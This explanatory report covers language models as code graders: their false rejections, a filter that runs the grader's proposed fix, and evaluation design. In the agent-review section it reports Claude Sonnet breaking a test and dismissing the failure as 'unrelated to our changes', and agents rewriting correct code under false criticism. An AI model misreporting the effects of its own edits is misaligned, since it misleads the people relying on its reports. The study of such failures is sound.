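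Some checkers for these tasks required a repair to contain particular code or be made in a particular place, so they rejected valid repairs without testing them. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. The models could test their checkers while writing them, but they often tried only solutions that fitted their mistaken assumptions, or never confirmed that any correct solution passed.

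An agent can limit the damage by treating a failed test as a reason to investigate. *CP-Agent* (2026) examines 19 cases in which correct contest programs failed model-written tests because the expected outputs or test conditions were wrong. In one case, the agent ran several independent checks after the failures and kept the correct program. None of the 19 false alarms made the agent fail a problem it had solved without those tests.

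## What happens when the grader's proposed fix is run?

When a grader rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, anyone can run both and compare their behaviour. If they behave identically, the rejection was probably a mistake. Jin and Chen's fix-guided verification filter, which uses this idea, more than halved their graders' average false-rejection rate. In Farrag's replication, it removed only about a third of the apparent false rejections, largely because many of the others turned out to be justified.

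### How the filter decides

The filter acts only when a grader returns NO with a proposed fix. It runs the submitted program and the fix on the benchmark's tests, and then on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. These inputs don't need expected outputs, because the filter compares the two programs with each other.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list of whole numbers, and a student submits this correct program:

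```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The table shows the four cases that Jin and Chen describe, with invented examples.

| Result | Example | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs pass and give the same outputs | The fix replaces `>` with `>=`, which makes no difference. | Change NO to YES |
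| Both programs fail | GPT-4o generates an empty list, and both programs crash. | Go back to the benchmark's own tests and ask the grader again, up to twice. Keep NO if this doesn't settle it. |
| Only the fix fails | The fix starts `best` at 0, so it returns 0 for the list −4, −2. | Change NO to YES |
| Only the submitted program fails | The student had started `best` at 0, and the fix starts it at `numbers[0]`. | Keep NO |

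The third rule is the riskiest because a grader can identify a real bug and then repair it badly, so a broken fix doesn't prove that the original program was right. The rule relies on the tests to catch any bug in the submitted program.

A fifth possibility is that both programs pass the benchmark's tests but give different outputs for one of the generated inputs. The filter can't determine which output is right, so it keeps the NO. This was the most common result in the replication.

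### The original result

Jin and Chen applied the filter to their five graders' answers to the Full prompt, which had made the graders much stricter. The table gives the rates before and after filtering. The false-acceptance averages come from the five models' published rates.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, correct rejected | Five-model average, correct rejected | Five-model average, buggy accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
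| HumanEval | 70.7% → 23.2% | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 88.7% → 40.0% | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 57.5% → 27.5% | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

For GPT-4o, the filter did little more than offset the additional wrong rejections caused by the longer Full prompt. With the Direct prompt and no filter, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs on HumanEval and 35.9% on MBPP. The other models benefited more. On average, the five models rejected 34.2% of correct HumanEval programs with the Direct prompt, about twice as many as with the Full prompt and the filter.

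The rise in false acceptances may be slightly larger than the averages show. Gemini 2.0 Flash's published false-acceptance rate fell by about a percentage point on both HumanEval and MBPP, but the filter can't cause a fall because it never changes a YES to a NO. Without Gemini, the average on HumanEval rises from 2.6% to 4.1%.

### What the replication found

Farrag ran Jin and Chen's filter on the six newer graders' answers, with GPT-6 Luna generating the extra inputs. With the Full prompt, the graders had rejected audited "correct" Python programs in 195 of 1,555 verdicts, or 12.5%. Running the programs gave these results:

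| Result | Rejections | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on every generated input | 39 | Reversed |
| The fix failed where the submitted program didn't | 23 | Reversed |
| Different outputs on at least one generated input | 82 | Kept |
| The submitted program crashed or didn't finish on an input that the fix could handle | 35 | Kept |
| Inconclusive | 16 | Kept |

The 62 reversals lowered the false-rejection rate to 8.6%. The filter also reversed 11 justified rejections of buggy programs, which helped raise the false-acceptance rate from 0.8% to 1.2%.

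The Direct prompt gives false-rejection rates similar to the filter's without running any code. After filtering, the graders rejected 6.1% of correct programs on HumanEval, 12.5% on MBPP and 9.7% on QuixBugs. With the Direct prompt alone, they rejected 5.5%, 11.8% and 10.1%. The filter is therefore most useful to someone who also wants the explanation and the fix.

A filter that needs hidden tests would be of little use to a reviewer who doesn't have them, so Farrag also tried it with only the examples in the requirement. This changed one of the 195 decisions. The best evidence comes from HumanEval, because MBPP and most QuixBugs tasks have no extra hidden tests. On the 162 HumanEval tasks that do have them, the two versions of the filter agreed on every verdict.

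In that comparison, the model that generated the inputs could still see one of the benchmark's tests. When Farrag limited it to the requirement's examples too, 18 decisions changed, nine in each direction, and the false-rejection rate stayed at 8.6%. The generated inputs matter more than the hidden tests because they show when two programs behave alike, which accounted for 39 of the 62 reversals.

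Running some tests is still better than running none. The assertions in the released MBPP tests never ran. With those tests, the filter left 14.2% of correct MBPP programs rejected, compared with 12.5% when the assertions worked. It also accepted eight buggy programs that the graders had rejected, none of which it accepted with working assertions.

### When the fix was right and the "correct" program was wrong

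In 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs, so the filter kept the grader's rejection. Farrag checked these cases against the requirements and found that the fix was usually right, so most of them were not the filter failures they appear to be. The requirement allowed the input in 64 cases, and of those it supported the fix's output in 57 and the "correct" program's output in only two.

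For example, suppose the benchmark's own solution for the function that finds the largest number starts `best` at 0, and all the tests use positive numbers. A fix that starts `best` at `numbers[0]` passes the same tests. But given −4 and −2, the benchmark's solution returns 0, while the fix correctly returns −2.

The 82 cases involve only 28 programs because several graders often rejected the same one. Even so, these counterexamples changed how Farrag interpreted the results and became one source of the corrected labels.

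The corrected labels also make the filter look less useful. Of the 195 rejections, 137 were of programs Farrag found defective. The filter upheld 105 of these rejections but reversed the other 32, presumably because neither the tests nor the generated inputs exposed the defect. It also reversed 30 of the remaining 58 rejections. More than half of its 62 apparent successes were therefore reversals of justified rejections.

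By these labels, the filter made the right decision 135 times out of 195, while keeping every rejection would have been right 137 times. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the filter, because many of the defects were obscure and some of the 58 programs had ambiguous requirements. Still, it shows that the filter's value depends on how often the grader is wrong. Jin and Chen's graders rejected so many correct programs that reversing a rejection was usually right.

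### What the fixes do to correct and buggy programs

Farrag also ran the fixes on the full set of tests used for the audit, this time including the Java programs. Of 406 fixes for programs with an audited "correct" label, 335 passed, 50 failed, and 21 didn't run because they changed a method's name or return type or imported an unavailable package. In total, 17.5% of the fixes replaced a program that passed its tests with one that didn't (95% confidence interval 9.9% to 25.0%).

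Many of those programs had real defects, so a change was sometimes justified. Of the 121 fixes for programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, 35 (28.9%) failed or didn't run. The interval is wide (14.1% to 43.7%) because the fixes cover only 57 programs. The share for defective programs was about 13%.

Fixes for buggy programs did much better. When graders rightly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their 3,643 fixes passed the task's tests. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the strongest test suites, the figure was 85.1%. The difference between stronger and weaker tests was largest for MBPP, where 68.0% of fixes passed MBPP+ but 98.0% passed on tasks with only the original three assertions. The two groups contained different tasks, but the weaker tests probably missed some bad fixes.

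At Farrag's adjudicated rates, a class of 100 students with 10 buggy submissions would receive about nine fixes that pass the tests. The grader would also reject about five correct programs, and its fixes would break one or two of them. Students could avoid most of that damage by running the old and new versions before accepting a change.

Cihan and colleagues had measured the same risk with older models. With the task description in the prompt, GPT-4o's suggestions caused 10.0% of HumanEval's reference solutions to fail their tests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's caused 12.4% to fail. Without the description, Gemini's figure doubled to 24.8%.

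These percentages look lower than Farrag's because Cihan and colleagues divided by all the correct programs, including those the model accepted. The prompt told the models to return accepted code unchanged. If they did, about 17% of GPT-4o's fixes and 37% of Gemini's broke a correct program. Farrag's figure for HumanEval is 28%, but the newer models rejected so few correct programs that they broke only about 2.4% of the total.

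Cihan and colleagues found that GPT-4o supplied a working correction for 67.8% of incorrect programs written by AI tools, and Gemini for 54.3%. Those bugs arose naturally, while most of the bugs in Farrag's study were planted, so newer models may not be the only reason for the higher success rate.

### When an agent acts on the review

Some software teams let one AI agent write code, a second review it and a third make the changes. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment with this arrangement on problems in open-source software. In one case, Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewing agent asked only for more tests. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which made an existing test fail. Sonnet dismissed the failure as "unrelated to our changes". Comparing the test's result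 before and after the edit would have shown that the edit caused the failure.

Imbue then ran the reviewer on 15 sets of changes that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them, and in six cases it recommended more tests. After another agent acted on the comments, one of the 15 no longer passed. In the broader experiment, review didn't significantly change the average score.

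Longer reviews led Sonnet, the weaker model, to do more than the reviewer had asked. It changed 46 lines on average when it received full comments and 19 when it received summaries, while Opus changed 11 with full comments and 9 with summaries. On one task, the full comments led Sonnet to rewrite code across eight files, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 of 17 to 8. Telling Sonnet it could skip changes it wasn't confident about prevented the worst damage.

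When most solutions are already correct, a reviewer's changes can break more of them than they fix. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed each other's solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and returned a final program without running anything. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude Opus 4.7's 10 failing solutions but broke 13 of the 106 that passed. Opus fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing solutions and broke 5 of the 83 that passed. The prompt always required a final program, which may have encouraged rewriting. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with a different one that failed.

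Agents also tend to believe false criticism. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that false accusations led agents to damage correct work in up to 60% of runs, depending on the model. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on 121 software problems. The agent solved 61% without a review, 53% with a false one and 93% with an accurate one.

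### When the filter can't help

The filter needs test inputs to run. Four HumanEval tasks and 14 of the 40 QuixBugs tasks have no example in the requirement, so a reviewer without hidden tests would have only the generated inputs, which can also be unsuitable. For some QuixBugs tasks about graphs (networks of connected points), GPT-6 Luna's inputs reached the programs in the wrong format. At least five of the 62 reversals depended on such inputs.

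Weak tests can make the filter accept a buggy program. Suppose a student's version of `largest` starts `best` at 0, and the grader rejects it but only changes `>` to `>=`. Both versions give the same output on every input, including a wrong answer of 0 for a list of negative numbers. If the tests contain only positive numbers, the filter will change a correct NO to a YES. Jin and Chen found the largest average rise in false acceptances on QuixBugs, which they attribute to its limited tests.

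A fix is even harder to judge when the submitted code adds a new feature. A project's existing tests check what the software did before, so the submitted code and the fix may both pass even if they implement the feature differently. Running both on generated inputs can reveal the difference, but somebody still has to read the requirement to decide which version is right.

There is little evidence from larger projects. Song and colleagues tried a prompt inspired by the filter on real code changes, though they didn't rerun the filter itself. False findings per change fell from 2.14 to 1.92, but the share of genuine findings that the reviewer kept also fell, from 58% to 54%.

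## How should an evaluation on known-good code be designed?

A university that wants to know whether a language model can mark first-year Python exercises without failing correct work would get a useful answer from about 300 tasks, each with one correct program and one buggy one. It should settle its programs, labels, prompts and scoring rules before it sees any verdicts, because each choice can change the false-rejection rate by several percentage points, and evaluators can easily favour whichever option gives the nicer result.

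### Choose tasks and correct programs

The tasks should resemble the work the grader will mark. A result on HumanEval's short functions is weak evidence about a 500-line project.

The correct programs should come from several kinds of author, such as teachers, students and language models. GPT-4 Turbo accepted fewer of the human-written programs in Crupi and colleagues' study, so a test with only one kind of author could give a misleading acceptance rate.

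The correct and buggy programs should also come from a similar mix of authors. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote 100 of the 178 correct programs but only 85 of the 1,682 others. A grader could do fairly well there by favouring GPT-4's style, without working out what any program does.

### Check the labels and keep the counterexamples

Every program should run on the strongest tests available, along with a dummy program that ought to fail. If the dummy passes, the tests are too weak or never ran. Where a label is in dispute, somebody has to compare the program with the written requirement and record the input that settles the matter. For the faulty MBPP factorial program, the record could look like this:

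```
task:      smallest number whose factorial is divisible by x
input:     7
returned:  6
required:  7
reason:    the factorial of 6 is 720, which 7 does not divide
decision:  change label from "correct" to "wrong"
```

Anyone who doubts the decision can run the program on 7. Farrag recommends publishing such counterexamples so that later studies can test a grader's objection directly.

The university should decide beforehand how to treat unclear requirements and programs that fail only on enormous numbers, because the treatment of those programs noticeably changed Farrag's results. It should also examine a random sample of accepted programs as closely as the rejected ones, so that the search for defects doesn't favour the graders. Ideally, the people checking the labels wouldn't know how any grader voted.

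### Add real bugs as well as planted ones

The evaluation should pair each correct program with a buggy one, because a test on correct programs alone can't distinguish a good grader from one that accepts everything. Planting bugs is the quickest way to make the buggy programs, but planted bugs are often easier to spot than real ones.

Mahmud tested twelve models on the same 42 hardware designs, with real bugs and with planted ones. The models missed the real bugs in 28 of 504 cases and the planted ones in 9 of 504, and ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than planted ones. With only 42 designs, no single model's accuracy differed reliably between the two sets, so the evidence for a difference comes from pooling the models' results.

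One possible reason, according to Mahmud, is that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one is in model-written code that looks right. The type of planted bug also seems to matter. Across a larger set of 50 planted bugs, the models missed 6 of 120 cases where the two branches of a conditional were swapped, but none of the 132 where a logical operator was swapped.

The university could take real bugs from last year's failed submissions, after confirming that each submission fails on an input the exercise allows. A few planted bugs are still useful because their exact location is known, so a marker can check whether the grader's explanation identifies it. The evaluation should report a separate false-acceptance rate for each kind of bug.

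### Fix the model, the prompt and the sampling

An evaluation should report the exact version of each model, because a product name isn't enough to identify it. Zhao and colleagues gave a dated version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Farrag found that Jin and Chen's paper and code list different identifiers for the Claude and Mistral models, so it is unclear which versions they tested.

Evaluators should also record when and how they accessed the model. Mahmud collected all the answers within two days. Farrag ran out of credit partway through and had to send some requests through different software, but had recorded which software each answer came through and could check whether the main result held without the rerouted ones.

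The exact prompt should stay the same throughout, including the layout of any test cases. Since a single wording may have unusual effects, two or three paraphrases are worth testing as separate conditions. A small pilot can reveal broken prompts; Farrag used 5% of the tasks for this.

Many studies set the temperature to zero to make the answers repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this merely to reduce noise, because it can change the quantity being measured. Suppose a grader's chance of accepting a correct program is spread evenly from one third to 1 across the programs. At the normal temperature, it accepts two thirds of them on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so it accepts every program whose chance was above one half. That is three quarters of the programs, which makes the same grader look about eight points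 more lenient.

The test should use the same setting that the university will use for marking. Asking for several answers per program reduces noise from sampling, but graders usually give the same answer each time, so spending the money on extra tasks will generally improve precision more. Repeated answers also have to be averaged for each program, not counted as if they came from separate programs.

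### Decide how to read a verdict

The software that extracts the verdict, called a parser, can introduce errors of its own. Taking the first YES or NO in the answer, as Jin and Chen did, works for a prompt that asks for the verdict first, but it would misread this answer:

```
There is NO input on which the loop fails.
Verdict: YES
```

A grader that reasons before its verdict tends to reject less correct code, so the university may well want a prompt that produces such answers. It could require a fixed last line and read only that:

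```python
def read_verdict(answer):
    lines = answer.strip().splitlines() or [""]
    last = lines[-1].strip(" *.").upper()
    return {"VERDICT: YES": "accept",
            "VERDICT: NO": "reject"}.get(last)
```

This function returns `None` if the last line is anything else. A strict rule like this will sometimes miss a clear answer. For example, Farrag's strict parser ignored answers that began with "NO." and continued on the same line. It disagreed with Jin and Chen's original parser on 28 answers. A model that read those answers matched the strict parser on 13 and the original on 11, and labelled the other four unclear. A person should therefore read a sample of the answers, including all those without a verdict if there are few enough.

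Discarding badly formatted answers can bias the result. Mahmud asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, but two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers began with ordinary prose. Those answers contained 11 of its 13 false rejections. Mahmud recovered the verdicts from all of these answers, but a stricter parser would have discarded most of the model's errors.

Some of a grader's answers may contain no verdict. In the easiest version of Zhao and colleagues' test, the verdict was missing from 0.16% of GPT-4o's answers and 44% of those from CodeGemma, a small open model. The simplest remedy is to calculate the false-rejection rate twice, first counting every missing verdict as an acceptance and then as a rejection. If a grader rejects 40 of 164 correct programs and gives no verdict on 8, the rate is between 24% and 29%. When Farrag did this, the estimated effect of the Full prompt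 moved only from 5.4 points to 5.6. For CodeGemma, the two rates could be more than 40 points apart.

If models can answer "unsure", the evaluation also needs a rule for scoring that answer. Mahmud let the models abstain and counted abstentions as errors. That makes sense if nobody will follow up on them, but a university that sends doubtful programs to a teacher should report abstentions separately.

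### How precise is the measured rate?

With the Direct prompt, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 HumanEval reference solutions in Jin and Chen's 2026 study, or 26.2%. Another 164 tasks of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying rate. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of programs and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

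centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For GPT-4o, the interval is centred on 26.8% with a half-width of 6.7 points, so it runs from about 20% to 33%. Another grader that rejected 22% of the same programs might be no better.

A perfect score has a margin of error too. If a grader rejects none of 300 correct programs, its true rate could still be close to 1%, because a grader with a rate of exactly 1% would get through 300 programs without a rejection about 5% of the time:

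0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

As a rule of thumb, if the grader rejects none of the programs, the upper bound on its false-rejection rate is 3 divided by the number of programs, or 10% for 30 programs.

Measuring a rate of about 25% to within five percentage points either way takes roughly 290 tasks, and measuring it to within two points takes about 1,800. The suggested 300 tasks are therefore enough to distinguish a grader that fails one correct program in four from one that fails one in ten, but not a 25% failure rate from a 23% one.

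These intervals account only for the random selection of tasks, not for faulty labels, a change of model version or an unlucky choice of prompt. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating which sources of randomness an interval represents.

### Count tasks, not copies

The formulas assume that every program provides new information. Jin and Chen's 533 MBPP pairs badly violate this assumption because they share only 91 reference solutions.

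GPT-4o's false-rejection rate on MBPP was 35.9%. If the 533 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points. If all copies of the same item got the same verdict, there would be only 91 independent observations, and the margin would be at least 10 points.

Less obvious repetition has a similar effect. Miller examined MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems that each appear in ten languages. Treating the translations of each problem as a group made the standard error, which determines the margin of error, almost twice as large. For a set with many questions about the same passages of text, the same adjustment made it three times as large. Code evaluations have the same structure when they include a Java translation of each Python task or several students' answers to one exercise.

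One solution is to resample whole tasks:

```python
import random

def task_interval(tasks, runs=10_000):
    rates = []
    for _ in range(runs):
        sample = random.choices(tasks, k=len(tasks))
        rejected = sum(t["rejected"] for t in sample)
        judged = sum(t["judged"] for t in sample)
        rates.append(rejected / judged)
    rates.sort()
    return rates[int(0.025 * runs)], rates[int(0.975 * runs)]
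```

Each entry in `tasks` holds the number of correct programs judged for one task and the number rejected. The function repeatedly draws a set of tasks at random, allowing the same task to appear more than once, and calculates the rejection rate each time. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval. All the programs for a task are drawn together, so duplicates don't make the interval too narrow. The method fails when no programs were rejected, because every draw then gives a rate of zero.

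Farrag grouped each HumanEval task with its Java translation and got nearly the same confidence intervals from resampling as from a formula. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that can compute grouped standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, their confidence intervals should be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

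### Compare prompts on the same programs

To compare two prompts, the university should give both the same programs and count the verdicts that change. Programs that get the same verdict from both prompts don't affect the difference. If *b* verdicts on correct programs change from acceptance to rejection and *c* change the other way:

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

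In Farrag's comparison of the Direct and Full prompts, *b* was 158, *c* was 22 and *n* was 2,537, which gives a difference of 5.4 percentage points with a margin of about 1.0 point. If the two prompts had judged separate sets of programs of that size, the margin would have been about 1.9 points. Farrag published a margin of about 1.4 points, which also allows for related programs.

This calculation requires the individual verdicts. GPT-4o rejected 43 HumanEval programs with Direct and 120 with Full. These published totals show that at least 77 programs changed from acceptance to rejection, but not how many changed the other way. A published evaluation should therefore include the verdict for every program.

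The university also needs to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Farrag acknowledges that a margin of five percentage points was generous, since it was about half of the graders' rate with the Direct prompt. In a class with 200 correct submissions, a difference of five points would mean ten more students wrongly failed, and the university may decide that even four would be too many.

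The number of programs needed depends on the smallest difference the test should detect. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists. Suppose both prompts grade the same correct programs, each from a different task, and about 7% of verdicts change between prompts, as in Farrag's study. Detecting a five-point difference then takes about 215 programs, and detecting a two-point difference takes nearly 1,400. If each prompt grades a separate set, detecting a five-point difference takes almost 700 programs per set.

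Finding no significant difference between two prompts doesn't show that they are equally good, because the test may have been too small. The prompts are shown to be close enough only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the chosen limit. An interval that crosses the limit is inconclusive.

Testing many models or prompts also makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 comparisons will look significant even if nothing has changed. In Mahmud's study, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 4.8 points when it gave its reason before its verdict. The p-value for this result was 0.043 on its own, but 0.39 after a correction for testing 12 models.

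### Why accuracy alone misleads

Accuracy depends on the mix of programs as well as on the grader. GPT-4o wrongly rejects 26.2% of correct programs and wrongly accepts 2.4% of buggy ones, so its accuracy is 86% on a test with equal numbers of each. If 90 of 100 programs were correct, its accuracy would fall to 76%, below the 90% that a grader would get by accepting everything. If only 10 of the 100 were correct, GPT-4o's accuracy would be 95%.

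The university could not work out from any of these figures how many students it would wrongly fail. An evaluation should always report the two error rates separately, and it can leave out accuracy.

### What does a rejection mean in a real class?

Suppose GPT-4o marks 100 programs, of which 10 are buggy. At its HumanEval rates, it rejects about 24 of the 90 correct programs and nearly all of the 10 buggy ones. About 71% of its rejections are therefore wrong. In general, if a share *s* of programs is buggy:

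share of rejections that are wrong = (1 − s) × FR / ((1 − s) × FR + s × (1 − FA))

Here FR is the false-rejection rate and FA is the false-acceptance rate. The next table gives the result for two kinds of class.

| Error rates used | 10 buggy in 100 | 30 buggy in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Direct prompt, original HumanEval labels | 71% | 39% |
| Farrag's graders, Full prompt, audited labels | 59% | 27% |
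| Farrag's graders, Full prompt, adjudicated labels | 35% | 12% |

Even within the same study, better labels cut the share of rejections by Farrag's graders that were wrong from 59% to 35%, when 10 programs in 100 are buggy. GPT-4o's 71% is also uncertain. The Wilson interval for its false-rejection rate puts the share between about 65% and 76%. If GPT-4o was right to reject all 17 of the faulty reference solutions, the share falls to about 62%, still over half.

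A grader's rejections are least trustworthy on easy exercises, where most students submit correct work. For each exercise, the university can estimate the share of buggy programs from past marks and use it to calculate how likely a rejected program is to be buggy.

The same error rates distort the apparent pass rate. In a class where 90% of programs are correct, GPT-4o would accept only about 67%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction:

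estimated share correct = (share accepted − FA) / (1 − FR − FA)

With GPT-4o's rates, this is (0.667 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.262 − 0.024), or 90%. The correction can recover the class's pass rate but doesn't show which students were wrongly failed. It also becomes unstable when a grader accepts correct and buggy programs at similar rates, because the denominator approaches zero.

The grader's error rates have to come from programs with known labels, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. In one example from Lee and colleagues, an interval less than 10 points wide required about 200 labelled items, even with unlimited unlabelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against assuming that a grader makes errors at the same rates on different models' work. The same caution would apply to using error rates from model-written programs to adjust students' marks.

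### Let the costs choose the prompt and the threshold

A stricter prompt is worth using if the benefit of catching more bugs outweighs the harm from extra false rejections, a point Jin and Chen make in general terms. In their HumanEval results, switching GPT-4o from the Direct prompt to the Full prompt added 77 false rejections among 164 correct programs and prevented 4 false acceptances among 164 buggy ones.

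If 10 in 100 programs were buggy, the switch would wrongly reject about 42 more programs and catch about 0.25 more bugs on average. It would be worthwhile only if missing a bug were more than about 170 times as bad as rejecting a correct program. If 30 in 100 were buggy, the ratio would be about 45. Few teachers would accept either trade-off, though a company checking code for a medical device might. The calculation leaves out the value of the explanations and fixes that Full also supplies.

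Costs can also set the threshold for rejecting a single program. If *q* is the chance that the program is buggy, accepting it has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a missed bug. Rejecting it costs (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false rejection. Rejection is the cheaper choice when:

q > cost of false rejection / (cost of false rejection + cost of missed bug)

The threshold for failing a program is a 10% chance that it is buggy if missing a bug is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct program, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad. In the class with 10 buggy programs, a program that GPT-4o rejects has only about a 29% chance of being buggy. A university that considers both errors equally bad should not fail a student on that evidence alone, but it could have a teacher look at the program.

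Some graders report a confidence that could serve as *q*, but many are overconfident, so the university would have to check it against known labels. When the verdict is the first word of the answer, the model's probability for YES can serve as a graded score, though many services don't provide it. Combining two graders can also move the threshold. In Mahmud's study, rejecting a design only if both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it gave a false-rejection rate of 0.9% and a false-acceptance rate of 3.5%. Rejecting a design if either Haiku or Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it missed no bugs but gave a false-rejection rate of 14%.

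The university should choose the threshold on one set of tasks and measure the error rates on another. Otherwise it will partly be fitting the threshold to chance variation in the results.

### Could the grader have seen the answers before?

HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so their reference solutions may be in the models' training data, a problem called contamination. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) cites studies that found many benchmark solutions, or similar code, in the training data of many models.

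Contamination could make a grader look better than it would be on new work. The grader might accept a reference solution because that code was in its training data, and detect a planted bug because the code differs from the memorised version. Contamination could also lead it to reject a correct student program because the program differs from the memorised solution.

Evidence about writing code suggests the effect could be large. *ELABORATION* (2025) compares programming-contest problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. GPT-4o solved 50.6% of the older problems and 38.7% of the newer ones, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 39.9% and 32.8%. The gap appears at every difficulty level, but the newer problems could still be harder than the older ones at the same level.

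There is less evidence about grading. Models in Mahmud's study did better on designs from an older public benchmark than on newer ones, but the newer designs were also longer, averaging about 49 lines compared with 26 for most of the others. In Jin and Chen's 2026 study, GPT-4o rejected between 26% and 73% of HumanEval's reference solutions, depending on the prompt. These solutions had been public for more than two years before its training data ended, so if it had seen them, that wasn't enough to make it accept them all. None of the grading studies isolates the effect of prior exposure, so its size is unknown.

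Using several solutions for each task makes memorisation harder, as Zhao and colleagues point out, but doesn't rule it out. New tasks are a stronger safeguard, though they may still resemble old ones. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* warns that using problems from after the cutoff may not be enough, so it also tests models on altered programs. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) adds that most studies of code models consider only complete leaked samples. A grader might instead have seen only the task or only the solution.

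The university could test for contamination directly by taking correct programs for old public tasks and for its own unpublished ones, and rewriting each program without changing what it does. Suppose acceptance falls from 90% to 80% on the public tasks after rewriting, but only from 85% to 83% on the unpublished ones. The extra eight-point fall would suggest that familiarity had helped with the public solutions. A similar fall in both groups would suggest ordinary sensitivity to style.

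### A checklist for reading someone else's result

- Does the paper give separate rates for correct programs rejected and buggy programs accepted? If it uses "false positive", which class is positive?
- Who wrote the correct programs, and what besides the benchmark's own label shows that they are correct?
- Are the bugs real, planted or both, and does every buggy program fail on an input that the task allows?
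- How many distinct tasks are there, and does the interval group programs that belong to the same task?
- Are the exact model version, prompt, temperature and date available?
- How many answers had no readable verdict, and would counting them differently change the conclusion?
- If the paper compares prompts or models, did they judge the same programs, and did the researchers say beforehand what difference would matter?
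- With the share of buggy programs in your own class or project, what fraction of the grader's rejections would be wrong?
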